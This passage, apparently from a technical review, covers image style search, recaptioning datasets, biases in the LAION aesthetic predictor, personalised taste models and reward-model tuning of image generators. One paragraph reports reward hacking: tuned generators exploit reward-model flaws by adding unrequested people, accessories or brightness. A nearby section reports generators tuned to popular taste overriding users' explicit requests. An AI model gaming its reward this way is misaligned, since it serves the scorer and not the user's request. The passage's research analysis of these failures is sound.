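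Later methods avoid CSD's special training. *DiffSim* (2024) measures style similarity with the internal features of an image generator. Kawarada, Yamada and colleagues (2025), in *Training-free Conditional Image Embedding Framework Leveraging Large Vision Language Models*, introduced DIOR, which tells a multimodal language model what to compare. They tested it on WikiArt and on DomainNet, which has photos, paintings, sketches and clip art of the same kinds of object. The table shows how often the closest image had the right label.

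| Model | DomainNet, style | DomainNet, object | WikiArt, style |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 81.7% | 69.2% | 59.3% |
| CSD | 83.5% | 61.3% | 58.2% |
| DIOR | 83.6% | 72.6% | 45.6% |

Training CSD for style lowered its score on objects by 8 points, which is a problem for users who want to specify both, such as a sofa in watercolour. DIOR avoids the trade-off because it produces a separate embedding for each instruction. But it did far worse than CLIP on WikiArt, and Kawarada and colleagues acknowledge that the method may be less effective in specialised fields.

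On WikiArt, CSD beat CLIP by 5 points in the original test but lost by 1 point in the test by Kawarada's team. The team had to select its own images, but CLIP scored almost the same in both tests, so a harder selection is unlikely to explain the change. CSD's advantage on fine art is therefore uncertain.

### Writing new captions for old images

If captions rarely mention style, developers can replace them through recaptioning. They write an instruction for a captioner, a multimodal language model that describes pictures. They run the captioner on every image in a collection and remove captions that are obviously broken. They then train a generator or search model on the new captions, sometimes mixed with the original ones. In the toy model above, a captioner that mentions watercolour whenever it detects the style raises $q$ from 0.1 towards 1.

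A model's output depends heavily on the instruction. In *CaptionQA* (2025), a benchmark for captions, captions averaged 22 words when the prompt asked for a very short caption, 356 when it said "Describe this image in detail", and 650 when it listed things to cover, including attributes such as colour.

OpenAI popularized the method with DALL-E 3. Its 2023 report, by James Betker and colleagues, describes training the generator on 95% synthetic captions and 5% original ones, so that the training data would still include the kind of text people write. Zeng, Luo and colleagues (*i1*, 2026) credit DALL-E 3 and Google's earlier Parti with showing that detailed synthetic captions improve generators, and report that most developers have used them since.

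### Re-LAION-Caption 19M

*Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* tests whether giving every caption the same structure also helps. The researchers started with the English part of Re-LAION-5B, a cleaned version of LAION-5B. They kept the 39.1 million images that were at least 1,024 pixels on each side and whose shorter side was at least two thirds as long as the longer one, then cropped them to squares.

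Three more filters cut the number of images to 19.1 million. The first removed images with a LAION aesthetic score of 4.73 or less. The second removed very dark and very bright images, because the brightest ones were often products on white backgrounds. This filter would probably have removed the grey catalogue sofa. The third removed images with moderate amounts of lettering, which was often too small or scribbled for the captioner to read.

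The researchers prompted LLaVA-Next, an open multimodal model, to caption each image in four numbered sentences covering the subject, the setting, the aesthetics, and the camera's angle and framing. For an image of a couple on a rocky beach, the third sentence mentioned a soft, pastel colour palette and a dreamy, romantic feel. In the prompt, "image aesthetics" worked better than "image style", and when the researchers asked for aesthetics and camera details in one sentence, the model ignored one of them.

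The team fine-tuned two generators, PixArt-Σ and Stable Diffusion 2, on these captions. As a control, they tuned the same generators on the same images and captions, but with the sentences in each caption shuffled. Stable Diffusion's CLIP text encoder accepts at most 77 tokens (words or pieces of words), so they added a second text encoder that could handle the full captions.

To score the results, they gave each generated image to a question-answering model and asked whether the image showed what the caption described. The score is the average probability the model assigned to "yes".

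| Generator and judge | Structured captions | Shuffled captions |
|---|---|---|
| PixArt-Σ, LLaVA | 0.863 | 0.856 |
| PixArt-Σ, InstructBLIP | 0.833 | 0.830 |
| Stable Diffusion 2, LLaVA | 0.828 | 0.812 |
| Stable Diffusion 2, InstructBLIP | 0.814 | 0.801 |

The structured captions scored higher in all four comparisons, but by at most 0.016. The team also tuned Stable Diffusion 2 for only 300 steps at three settings, because long training could oversaturate the colours. In these shorter runs, the differences ranged from 0 to 0.003. LLaVA belongs to the same family as the captioner, so it may be biased towards images that match that captioner's typical output.

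These results only weakly support using a consistent sentence order. They don't show how much recaptioning itself helps, because the team didn't train a generator on the original alt-text for comparison. They are also limited evidence about style, because each question covered the whole caption. A generator could have done better by drawing the right objects, without any change in its colours or brushwork.

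### What recaptioning can cost

Captioners make mistakes. On some crowded pictures LLaVA-Next got stuck in a loop, and its description of a pile of sports equipment repeated "a blue bag" dozens of times. The team ran 17,320 defective cases again, which fixed only 122, and discarded the rest. The discarded images were 0.09% of the total, but a script can only catch captions that break the template, so it will miss one that calls a gouache painting a watercolour. The aesthetics and camera sentences also often repeated information from the first two sentences, and the researchers found no good way to remove the repetition.

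If one captioner describes every image in a collection, it repeats the same kinds of errors throughout, so the choice of captioner matters. When Zeng and colleagues trained the same generator on captions from each of five models, its performance varied substantially.

Recaptioning can also remove names. Web authors often know who made a picture, and Somepalli's team could build their style dataset only because some alt-text names the artist. Users want those names too. Xie and colleagues found that most of the prompt terms with the highest average image ratings were artists' names. A captioner that doesn't recognise the artist will describe the palette instead. The generator may still learn the look, but users will no longer be able to get it by typing the artist's name. The names of rare craft techniques and local types of furniture would be lost in the same way.

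Somepalli and colleagues asked image generators for "a painting in the style of" each of 96 artists and compared the results with the artists' real work. Stable Diffusion 1.4 captured the style of Greg Rutkowski, a fantasy illustrator, but version 2.1 didn't. They cite a report that the developers had excluded his work from the later version's training data. Version 2.1 also has a different text encoder, which could also explain the difference. Recaptioning could break the link between an artist's name and style even if the pictures stay in the training data, although the Re-LAION-Caption 19M experiments didn't test for this. Keeping some original captions, as OpenAI did, is one way to limit the loss.

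The last drawback comes from the length of the new captions. Zeng and colleagues trained generators on ImageNet-22K, which has about 14 million photos, using different mixtures of short and long synthetic captions. They tested the generators on GenEval, whose short prompts ask for particular objects, attributes and arrangements. They also tried repeating each prompt 12 times and having a small language model expand it into a paragraph.

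| Long captions in training | Original prompt | Repeated 12 times | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.60 |
| 20% | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| 60% | 0.37 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| 100% | 0.17 | 0.49 | 0.73 |

The generator trained only on long captions failed on most short prompts. Repeating the prompt text alone nearly tripled its score, so prompt length caused much of the failure. Rewriting the prompts to add details worked even better. It also helped the generator trained only on short captions, which suggests that the details are useful in themselves.

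Zeng's team conclude that developers should train only on long captions and rewrite every prompt. But in their tests, a generator trained on 60% long captions did just as well on rewritten prompts as one trained only on long captions, and more than twice as well on the original prompts. That mixture would be safer for users who don't want their words changed. The tests used GenEval, which doesn't measure artistic style, so the best mixture for style could be different.

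Other developers' generators may have a similar weakness. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026), which trains image classifiers on generated pictures, reports that newer generators need very detailed prompts to produce useful training images. Besides captions, later preference tuning can affect style by leading a generator to override unusual requests.

### Embeddings that accept an instruction

A search engine could also leave the captions unchanged and embed each image together with a text that names the relevant aspect, much as VLM2Vec did with questions about the time of day. The resulting instructed embedding could match pictures by colour palette and ignore the objects in them. *FocalLens* (2025) trains a model to produce such embeddings from existing sets of images with questions and answers. Its developers warn that it may do poorly on specialised concepts that those sets don't contain.

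DIOR, a method from Kawarada's team, needs no training. It gives a multimodal language model an image and the prompt "Describe the image in one word regarding" followed by an aspect, such as colour. The model calculates its first word from a long list of numbers, and DIOR uses that list as the embedding. If the aspect is colour, pictures of a red van and a red sports car should get similar embeddings.

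The researchers tested this on five datasets with 11 aspects in total. For each query image, the model had to find others with the same colour, texture or other property. If a query has $R$ correct matches in the collection, the score counts only the first $R$ results and gives more credit for hits near the top. For example, if there are four correct matches and the model's hits are in first and third place, the score is (1/1 + 2/3) / 4 = 0.42, or 42%.

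| Method | Car model | Car colour | Background colour | Clothing texture | Average of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 72.3 | 5.8 | 6.8 | 18.4 | 31.0 |
| EVA-CLIP, about 40 times larger | 91.9 | 5.9 | 6.8 | 18.8 | 37.8 |
| One-word caption, then a text embedding | 49.6 | 14.8 | 12.7 | 14.6 | 29.5 |
| DIOR with Llama 3.2 | 88.0 | 14.7 | 17.8 | 26.0 | 44.5 |
| DIOR with Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 73.2 | 15.0 | 16.8 | 33.9 | 46.7 |

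A much larger CLIP-style model was better at telling car models apart but no better at matching colours. DIOR more than doubled CLIP's colour scores, and this gain depended on the instruction. Removing the aspect from the prompt lowered DIOR's car colour score with Llama 3.2 from 14.7 to 6.6, and removing only the words "in one word" lowered it to 7.8.

The scores for colour are still low, and for car colour DIOR did no better than the simpler method of writing down one word and embedding it. Its advantage was greater for properties that are hard to describe in one word, such as texture. All of these aspects are more concrete than artistic style, and DIOR's poor result on WikiArt suggests that asking about style doesn't help much when the model can't tell similar painters apart.

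### One query, three methods

Suppose a collection contains the catalogue photo of the grey sofa, a watercolour of a living room with a sofa, and a watercolour of a harbour. Someone searches for "sofa in watercolour". The photo scores 1 for subject and 0 for style, the living room scores 0.8 for subject and 1 for style, and the harbour scores 0 for subject and 1 for style. As a simplification, the final score is a weighted average of the subject and style scores.

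Training fixes the weights a plain embedding gives to subject and style, which might be 0.9 and 0.1. The photo then scores 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.90 and the living room scores 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.82, so the photo ranks first.

A language model could rewrite the query as "a loose watercolour painting of a sofa, soft washes of colour, visible paper texture". More of the text would then describe style, so the weights might shift to 0.7 and 0.3.

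DIOR compares images with each other, so for the third method the user supplies any watercolour as an example and names "artistic medium" as the aspect to compare. The resulting score ignores the subject, so the harbour and the living room score the same. The search engine therefore has to average this score with an ordinary match score for "sofa".

| Image | Plain | Rewritten | Instructed only | Instructed, plus "sofa" |
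|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo of grey sofa | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Watercolour living room | 0.82 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Watercolour harbour | 0.10 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

In this example, both rewriting and the instructed embedding rank the right picture first, but the instructed embedding does so by a much wider margin. This may not hold for media that are harder to recognise than watercolour.

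The main drawback of instructed embeddings is that they take more computation. In Kawarada's tests, the fastest version of DIOR took 90 milliseconds to embed an image for three aspects, while CLIP needs about 12 for its single embedding. At those speeds, embedding 8 million images on one processor would take about eight days with DIOR and 27 hours with CLIP. The DIOR embeddings would cover only the aspects that the engineers chose in advance. For any other request, the search engine could apply the instruction to only the top 100 results of an ordinary search, which would take about 7 seconds on the same hardware.

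## Whose taste does an aesthetic score measure?

Several of the methods described so far depend on one small model, the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor. Zhang's team used its scores to decide which images their search model should prefer, and the Re-LAION-Caption 19M dataset leaves out low-scoring pictures. The software's description, *CLIP+MLP Aesthetic Score Predictor*, defines the score as "how much people like on average an image". Most of these people were members of a photo contest website, and the rest were a few hundred AI enthusiasts.

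### How the predictor works

The predictor is a linear readout, like those Sonthalia's team fitted to CLIP embeddings. RiversHaveWings (2021), a developer posting on Twitter, had already fitted one to AVA's average ratings and found that steering an image generator along the readout's direction could make its pictures look better.

Christoph Schuhmann, LAION's founder, trained similar models for the group. Schuhmann (2022), in *LAION-Aesthetics*, explains that they predict how people answered the question "How much do you like this image on a scale from 1 to 10?" For an image with the CLIP embedding $x$, the score is

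$$\text{score}(x) = w \cdot \frac{x}{\|x\|} + b$$

The embedding has 768 numbers, $w$ contains a fitted weight for each, and $b$ is a constant. Dividing the embedding by its length leaves only its direction. pyiqa's *LAION-Aesthetics Predictor* documents this step.

The first version learned from about 5,000 ratings of AI-generated images. For the second, Schuhmann added far more ratings and also tried nonlinear networks. Some predicted the ratings slightly more accurately, but he kept a linear model because he liked its ranking of LAION's images best.

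A weighted sum can reward a picture for its subject as well as its quality. Suppose that one direction in the embedding measures how much a picture resembles a landscape, another measures how well composed it is, and the predictor computes 4.5 + 1 × landscape + 1.5 × composition. A careless landscape with values of 0.8 for landscape and 0.2 for composition scores 5.6, while a well-composed photo of a sofa with values of 0 and 0.6 scores 5.4. If the raters liked landscapes, the regression gives the landscape direction a positive weight, which raises the scores of even badly composed landscapes.

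### How developers use the scores

Schuhmann scored all 2.37 billion LAION-5B images with English captions and published subsets at six thresholds.

| Minimum score | Image-text pairs | Share of English images |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 1.2 billion | 51% |
| 4.75 | 939 million | 40% |
| 5 | 600 million | 25% |
| 6 | 12 million | 0.5% |
| 6.25 | 3 million | 0.1% |
| 6.5 | 625,000 | 0.03% |

The developers of the first Stable Diffusion trained it on the images that scored 5 or more. Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) report in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* that researchers often fine-tune generators on the 6.5 subset and that companies have filtered internal datasets with the predictor.

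Researchers also use the predictor to judge generated images. One group measured quality as the percentage of a generator's images that scored above 6.5. This measure is circular if researchers used the same predictor to select the generator's training data, because the generator then scores well for imitating images the predictor rated highly.

LAION also used the scores in search. It averaged the CLIP embeddings of all images in each score band and let users add a high band's average to their query's embedding. This moves the query towards attractive pictures in general.

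The scale has no fixed meaning. LAION's team looked at samples scored by the first version and judged that images above 5 looked good, and that lower-scoring images were useful for training CLIP but of limited use for training generators. By their counts, about 43% of the English images scored at least 5 with that version, but only 25% did with the second. Using 5 as the threshold after switching to the second version would therefore have left far fewer images.

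### Who rated the training images

Taylor's team traced the second version's ratings through public documents. They found three sources.

| | AVA | Simulacra Aesthetic Captions | LAION-Logos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 255,530 | 146,372 | 26,730 |
| Type | Contest photos, 2002–2012 | AI-generated pictures | Web images with logos |
| Raters | Users of dpchallenge.com | 294 AI enthusiasts | 18 AI enthusiasts |
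| Average ratings per image | 210 | 1.2 | 1.5 |

The predictor learned from one average score per image, and Schuhmann included each dataset once. A score based on a single AI enthusiast's vote therefore counted as much as one based on about 200 photographers' votes. The Simulacra set makes up 34% of the training images, and its 50 most active volunteers gave 87% of its ratings. Those 50 people therefore supplied nearly 30% of the scores the model learned from.

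According to the Simulacra documentation, these volunteers were largely Western, educated and well-off, with tastes that lean towards fantasy and the esoteric. The photographers voted on dpchallenge.com, where members compare entries on a set theme, such as skyscapes, so a 6 in one contest may not equal a 6 in another. The AVA paper reports that photos in contests on unpleasant themes, such as fear, tended to get lower scores, and that voters disagreed most about unconventional photos. The average score hides this disagreement, because a photo that everyone finds passable can get the same score as one that half the voters love and half dislike.

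### The LAION audit

Taylor's team tested the predictor on three collections: the 1.2 billion LAION images that score at least 4.5, the Metropolitan Museum of Art's public-domain images, and WikiArt. In the LAION collection, they compared images that scored above 6.5 with those that scored below it.

The higher threshold changes where the images come from. In the whole collection, many of the largest sources are shops, stock-photo agencies and general web hosts. Among images scoring above 6.5, sites where independent artists and photographers show or sell their work, such as DeviantArt and 500px, are much more prominent. A user who is tired of grey catalogue sofas would welcome this change, but it also gives the work of independent artists, who didn't agree to its use, an outsized role in training generators that may compete with them.

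To find out which subjects pass the threshold, the team searched the captions for words that refer to groups of people. For each word, they calculated the pointwise mutual information, the same quantity that describes the ideal match between an image and a text:

$$\text{PMI} = \log\frac{p(\text{word and 6.5+})}{p(\text{word})\,p(\text{6.5+})} = \log\frac{p(\text{6.5+} \mid \text{word})}{p(\text{6.5+})}$$

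About 0.05% of the 1.2 billion images pass by scoring 6.5 or more. If 0.1% of the images with "harbour" in the caption passed, that would be twice the average rate, and the word's PMI would be positive. A word's PMI is zero if its images pass as often as average. The PMI for "white" was −0.95, which with natural logarithms means that its images passed about 39% as often as average.

"Woman" or "women" had the highest PMI of all the words tested. Captions that mention men or LGBTQ+ people were less likely to pass. Captions that mention Hindus, Buddhists or Christians were more likely to pass than those that mention Jews or Muslims. The 6.5 subset has 15,706 captions with "woman" or "women", but only 102 that match the search for "gay", 20 for "lesbian", 9 for "transgender" and none for "non-binary".

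These results describe captions, which are a poor record of who is in the picture. Taylor and colleagues note that writers rarely mention that someone is white, so the low PMI for "white" and "European" may be weak evidence about photos of white people. "White" also matches black-and-white photos and white sofas, and "Christian" is a common first name. The source websites also affect PMI. If portrait photographers write "woman" in their captions more often than shops do, the word will have a high PMI even if the predictor scores photos of men and women alike.

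The imbalance matters for generators whatever its cause, because they learn what a word means from the images captioned with it. A generator fine-tuned on the 6.5 subset encounters "transgender" at most nine times per pass through the data. But the first Stable Diffusion used a threshold of 5, and the comparison at 6.5 doesn't show how large the imbalance was at that lower threshold.

### Paintings and museum objects

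The museum's records are more reliable than alt-text because they include each object's origin and medium. Only 3,284 of its 249,351 images scored 6 or more, and 97% of those came from five of its 19 departments, the first five in the table.

| Department | Images | Median score | 6 or more | 6.5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian Art | 30,597 | 4.93 | 1,240 | 60 |
| Photographs | 6,685 | 5.40 | 548 | 15 |
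| European Paintings | 2,289 | 5.73 | 483 | 35 |
| The American Wing | 12,292 | 4.86 | 474 | 49 |
| Drawings and Prints | 60,889 | 5.06 | 435 | 13 |
| Islamic Art | 13,054 | 4.56 | 15 | 0 |
| European Sculpture and Decorative Arts | 37,709 | 4.72 | 12 | 1 |
| Greek and Roman Art | 30,011 | 4.29 | 7 | 0 |
| Egyptian Art | 13,269 | 4.65 | 3 | 0 |
| Africa, the Ancient Americas and Oceania | 6,191 | 4.71 | 0 | 0 |

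Taylor's team conclude that the predictor favours Western and Japanese art and judges other art by Western taste. Of the 177 images that scored 6.5 or more, 72 are oil paintings and 60 are Japanese woodblock prints. The printmakers Hokusai and Hiroshige made 55 of them.

The same table supports another explanation, that photos of three-dimensional objects may score lower than reproductions of paintings. European sculpture and decorative art has almost the same median as art from Africa, the Americas and Oceania, and a smaller share of it scores at least 6 compared with Islamic art. Greek and Roman art, which is central to the Western tradition, has the lowest median. These departments hold many three-dimensional objects. A reproduction of a painting fills the frame with the artist's composition, while a photo of a vase mainly documents an object, like the catalogue photo of the sofa. Taylor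 and colleagues acknowledge that a preference for flat, figurative art may explain part of the pattern. Comparing only paintings, such as Persian miniatures and European works of similar size, would help separate the effect of culture from that of medium.

The damage to a dataset is similar either way, since an aesthetic-score cutoff of 6 would remove every image from the African, American and Oceanian department.

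WikiArt, with 81,444 images, avoids much of this problem because it consists mainly of Western art from the mid-1800s to the mid-1900s. The predictor gave scores of 6 or more to 47% of the cityscapes, 40% of the portraits and 35% of the landscapes, but to none of the 4,968 abstract paintings. Of 214 works by Edouard Cortès, a French painter of city scenes, 208 scored at least 6.5. Only one of Picasso's 762 works and none of Dalí's 479 did. These gaps are the audit's clearest evidence of a bias in taste, because differences in culture or medium can't easily explain them.

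Taylor's team also see a "male gaze" in the predictor's preference for captions about women. The WikiArt scores give this reading little support, because only 6% of the nude paintings scored 6 or higher.

### Does the predictor measure realism?

Taylor and colleagues suggest that the score measures photorealism more than beauty. Some results don't fit this description well. Impressionist paintings have a slightly higher median score (5.89) than realist ones (5.87), and woodblock prints hardly look like photographs. Baidu's *ERNIE-Image Technical Report* (2026) says that the predictor overrates AI-generated pictures, anime and casual snapshots, though it shows only a few examples and presents a rival model. A preference for recognisable places and people would fit all these results better than photorealism.

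Image defects also affect the score. Xu (2026), in *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, made the skin in 210 photos of real faces lighter or darker in small steps. The predictor's score tended to fall either way. It fell by a similar amount when Xu changed the lightness of everything except the skin, and about six times as much when Xu blurred the photo. The predictor seems to penalise visible alteration more than a particular skin tone.

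Xu got a very different result with 54 AI-generated faces, where the predictor gave clearly higher scores to the darker versions. An audit that used only generated faces would have found a strong effect that doesn't appear in real photos. But Xu compared edited copies of the same face, so the experiment can't show whether photos of women score higher than photos of men. It also has no bearing on the museum results.

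### What the predictor's history can explain

Taylor's team combined their audit with a trace ethnography, which uses the documents people left behind to reconstruct how they made something. They read the announcement, the code, the datasets and AVA's research paper, and found an unlisted ten-minute video through LAION's public chat server. In the video, Schuhmann explains that he chose the linear model by looking at the results and that he followed his own taste in using each dataset once. He also encourages others to improve on his work.

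We know from these sources who supplied the ratings and who made the decisions, but not which decision caused which bias. Photographs make up about 60% of the training images, which may be why abstract art scores so low. But the embeddings come from CLIP, so CLIP's own training could also have contributed. Retraining the predictor without AVA, and then without the AI-generated pictures, would test this directly. That should be easy, because the ratings are public and fitting a linear model takes little computing power.

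Taylor and colleagues go further and describe the predictor as designed to one man's taste. Schuhmann used his own taste to choose between several possible models, but all of them learned from other people's ratings. He may have influenced the subsets' thresholds and the choice of datasets more than the model's weights.

### The case for a common score

Once CLIP has embedded an image, the aesthetic predictor needs only a weighted sum of 768 numbers to score it, so scoring billions of images is practical. Without some automatic filter, an image generator would learn from every blurred thumbnail and spam banner in the web crawl.

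People also agree to some extent about what looks good. The evidence is that a readout from CLIP embeddings can reach a correlation of 0.72 with AVA's average ratings. But individual votes are much harder to predict than the average of 200, so a common score matches any one person's taste less well than that figure suggests.

Baidu's developers still consider a common score useful, and they use their own to filter and sample the training data for their ERNIE-Image generator. They sort the images into 10,000 categories, and within each category, images with higher scores appear more often in training. A photo of a sofa is then compared with other photos of sofas instead of with photos of mountain lakes, which removes much of the advantage that a popular subject gives. Some of the advantage remains because categories with higher scores also get more weight overall.

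The developers trained their scoring model by asking annotators which of two images looked better. They used a Swiss-system tournament, which pairs images with similar records in each round and so needs fewer comparisons to produce a reliable ranking. When several annotators shared a tournament, their conflicting standards made the results inconsistent, so the developers gave each annotator a separate one. They also admitted only people who passed a test of aesthetic judgment.

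They then compared scoring models on 1,000 images rated by people with training in art, design or photography, many of them from Chinese institutions. The rank correlation with these ratings was 0.74 for Baidu's model and 0.29 for LAION's. Baidu's model had an advantage because the company collected its training ratings in much the same way. Even so, LAION's low correlation shows that its scores can carry over poorly to different images and judges.

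An aesthetic filter meant to remove only the worst pictures can remove others too, even at a moderate threshold. The median score is below 5 in 15 of the museum's 19 departments, so the threshold used for Stable Diffusion would discard at least half the images in each of those 15. It would also discard at least half of WikiArt's abstract paintings.

### Several scores

Linear predictors take little compute, which is an equally good argument for having several. Most of the compute goes into the embedding, and once that is computed, ten different scores would need only ten weighted sums. With separate scores, a developer could remove blurred images without also removing abstract ones.

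Taylor's team recommend measures that describe an image, such as how photorealistic it is, instead of measures meant to rank its beauty. AVA already has descriptive labels of this kind, with contests grouped into 14 photographic styles, including motion blur and long exposure. A user could ask for more or less of any such quality, and a dataset's documentation could state which ones the developers selected for.

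Different tasks may need different scores too. Yang and colleagues tuned existing aesthetic models to choose between near-identical images. The models improved at this but became much worse at rating ordinary photos. For one of them, the correlation with AVA's ratings fell from 0.78 to 0.47. The team's own model did both tasks well after training on them in alternation.

### Personal scores

With descriptive scores, users still have to say what they like. Personal scores are an attempt to infer this from their past ratings. For *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste*, Maerten, Verwiebe and colleagues (2026) collected about 70,000 ratings from about 200 people. The ratings covered 5,077 images made with the recent generators Flux 2 and Nano Banana. Each image was rated by 15 people, so the researchers could study disagreements that an average would hide.

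Their predictor, PAMELA, combines embeddings of the image and its prompt with the user's age, gender and other details. It also learns an embedding for each person in the training data. A new user has no such embedding, so the researchers build a taste profile from 15 images that the user has rated:

$$\text{profile} = \frac{\sum_i r_i\, v_i}{\sum_i r_i}$$

Here $v_i$ is the embedding of image $i$ and $r_i$ is the user's rating. If someone gives 4 to a watercolour with the embedding (1, 0) and 1 to a photo with the embedding (0, 1), the profile is (0.8, 0.2), which is closer to the watercolour's embedding. The system then finds the five training users with the most similar profiles and blends their embeddings.

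The researchers tested PAMELA on 27 new users and compared it with general models, including HPSv3, a reward model trained on human preferences. The first two columns measure agreement with individual users, and the last measures agreement with each image's average rating.

| Model | Correlation, individual | Pairs in the user's order | Correlation, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION predictor | 0.152 | 51.1% | 0.151 |
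| HPSv3 | 0.402 | 64.3% | 0.508 |
| PAMELA | 0.451 | 66.3% | 0.527 |

The LAION predictor did barely better than guessing, which is a serious problem for anyone who uses it to judge the output of current generators. PAMELA's lead over HPSv3 is much smaller, at two percentage points on pairs. Some of this lead has nothing to do with personal taste, since PAMELA still did slightly better than HPSv3 without any information about the user (last column), probably in part because it had trained on the same kind of images.

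Pairs on which users disagree are a better test. If one person prefers image A and another prefers B, a single score for everyone must be right for one and wrong for the other, so it can't do better than 50%. PAMELA chose correctly 61.4% of the time for people in its training data and 55.2% for new users. The model learns something about individual taste, but 15 ratings don't reveal much of it.

Many apparent disagreements may also be noise. People who like two images about equally rarely give them exactly the same rating, and the test counts even a tiny difference as a preference. When the researchers left out pairs with close ratings, PAMELA's accuracy rose to nearly 80%.

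PAMELA was also used to rewrite prompts for six users, and participants compared the resulting pictures without knowing their origin. Pictures adapted to the participant's own taste scored 1065 on the Elo scale, which is used to rank chess players. Pictures adapted to someone else's taste scored 1038, and the unadapted originals scored 1016. By the standard Elo formula, a picture adapted to the viewer would beat one adapted to another person about 54% of the time and the original about 57% of the time. Almost half of the improvement over the original therefore came from changes that also suited other people.

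Personal scores can also introduce stereotypes when a system knows little about the user. *AesBiasBench* (2025) tests chat models for bias by gender, age and education when they predict how someone will respond to an image. PAMELA can make a prediction from demographic details alone, and when Maerten's team used it this way, pictures for younger users came out more saturated. A young user who prefers muted colours would get worse results from such a profile than from no profile.

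## Do models tuned to popular taste ignore users who want something else?

Someone designing a poster about loneliness might ask an image generator for "a blurred, gloomy photo of a grey sofa". Developers tune many generators on human preferences, and one tuned too strongly toward them may instead return a sharp photo of a sofa in warm evening light, because people usually choose pictures like that.

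### How reward models learn from human choices

LAION's aesthetic predictor scores an image without using its prompt. The reward models that developers now use to tune generators score the image and prompt together, so in principle they can give a gloomy picture a high score when the user asked for gloom. The table compares three common reward models, using figures from *Follow-Your-Preference++* (2026) and *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025). BLIP, like CLIP, is a model that matches images with text, and Qwen2-VL is a multimodal language model.

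| Reward model | Built on | Human comparisons | Who chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | BLIP | 137,000 | Annotators |
| PickScore | CLIP | 584,000 | Users of image generators |
| HPSv3 | Qwen2-VL | 1.5 million | Two thirds annotators, one third users |

All three models learn from people's choices between two images for the same prompt. Ma and colleagues show that the models' published losses all reduce to the Bradley-Terry loss, although some papers write it differently. HPSv3 refines this approach by predicting a range of likely scores for each image instead of a single number, so that a few mistaken choices distort the model less. This raised its agreement with people on its own test set only from 76.3% to 76.9%.

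For the new comparisons in HPSv3, Ma's team showed each pair of images to between 9 and 19 annotators. The team accepted only people who had agreed with a panel of professional artists on at least 16 of 20 test pairs. The instructions asked annotators to weigh detail, artistry, aesthetics and other qualities, and warned them not to consider only how well the image matched the text, so an annotator could follow the instructions and still choose a beautiful picture over a more faithful one.

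The team then kept only the pairs for which their confidence in the majority's choice exceeded 95%, though the paper also mentions a 90% threshold. Confidence can exceed the share of votes; one example with eight of nine votes has a confidence of 0.98. But annotators agreed only 76.5% of the time on average, so the rule probably removed many pairs.

Some of those pairs were worth removing, such as two nearly identical pictures or a pair that annotators judged carelessly. But the rule also removes pairs that reflect real and lasting differences in taste. Suppose that 12 of 18 annotators prefer a bright painting of a sofa to a murky one. If the pair stayed in the training data with all its votes, the model would learn a modest score difference of log 2, or about 0.69, which gives the murky painting a one-in-three chance of being preferred. Without such pairs, the model learns mainly from cases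 on which nearly everyone agreed, and must extrapolate to those on which people disagree.

Ma and colleagues acknowledge that annotators often couldn't agree on subjective images and that this limits the dataset. Nearly 89% of the annotators were between 18 and 40 years old. A third of the training pairs came from users and weren't subject to the 95% rule, so some disputed choices remain. Requests for unattractive pictures may still be rare in the data, because many sample prompts contain phrases such as "highly detailed", "8K" and "masterpiece".

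### How a reward steers a generator

Most current generators start from random noise and turn it into a picture in a series of small steps. Developers often tune them with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping*, explain how it works. The generator makes a group of images for one prompt, and the reward model gives each image a score $r_i$. Each image then gets an advantage, which measures how much better it is than the rest of the group:

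$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

Training makes the steps that led to images with positive advantages more likely and the steps that led to images with negative advantages less likely.

Suppose the generator makes four pictures for the loneliness poster, and the reward model gives more weight to beauty than to the prompt. A sharp, sunny sofa scores 12, a sharp but dim one scores 11, a slightly blurred one scores 10, and the blurred, gloomy one that the user wanted scores 9. The mean is 10.5 and the standard deviation is 1.12, so the advantages are 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. The update pushes the generator most strongly towards the sunny picture, which ignored the request, and away from the gloomy one that the user wanted.

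Dividing by the standard deviation can make this worse. Sun's team compare a group with scores of 0.360, 0.370, 0.380 and 0.390 to one with scores of 0.366, 0.367, 0.368 and 0.369. The differences in the second group are ten times smaller and may be pure noise, but both groups get the same advantages. So even a reward model that gave the four sofas nearly equal scores could push the generator hard towards the sunny one.

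If training continues long enough, the generator may start to exploit flaws in the reward model, earning higher scores with changes that nobody requested. Researchers call this reward hacking. In *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026), a tuned generator sometimes added people whom the prompt hadn't mentioned, and it drifted towards anime when the prompt didn't specify a realistic style. Ma and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on several reward models and found that HPSv2, HPSv3's predecessor, led it to add meaningless accessories and spots of light. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) lists brightness, contrast and saturation among the superficial features that a generator can exploit.

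### Testing requests for unattractive pictures

In *Aesthetic Alignment Risks Assimilation*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a user explicitly asks for something most people dislike. They took 300 captions from MS-COCO and had Qwen3-VL, a large multimodal language model, rewrite each one to request two to four unpopular effects, such as blur, clashing colours, poor lighting or a gloomy mood. They then gave both the original and rewritten captions to ten generators, which produced a conventional image and an unattractive one for each pair of prompts.

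Qwen3-VL also judged which of the two images better fitted the rewritten prompt. To check these verdicts, the researchers had 18 people each judge ten cases from a set of 40. Agreement between Qwen3-VL and the people's average verdict was 0.80 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Excluding ties, Qwen3-VL matched the average verdict in 92% of cases.

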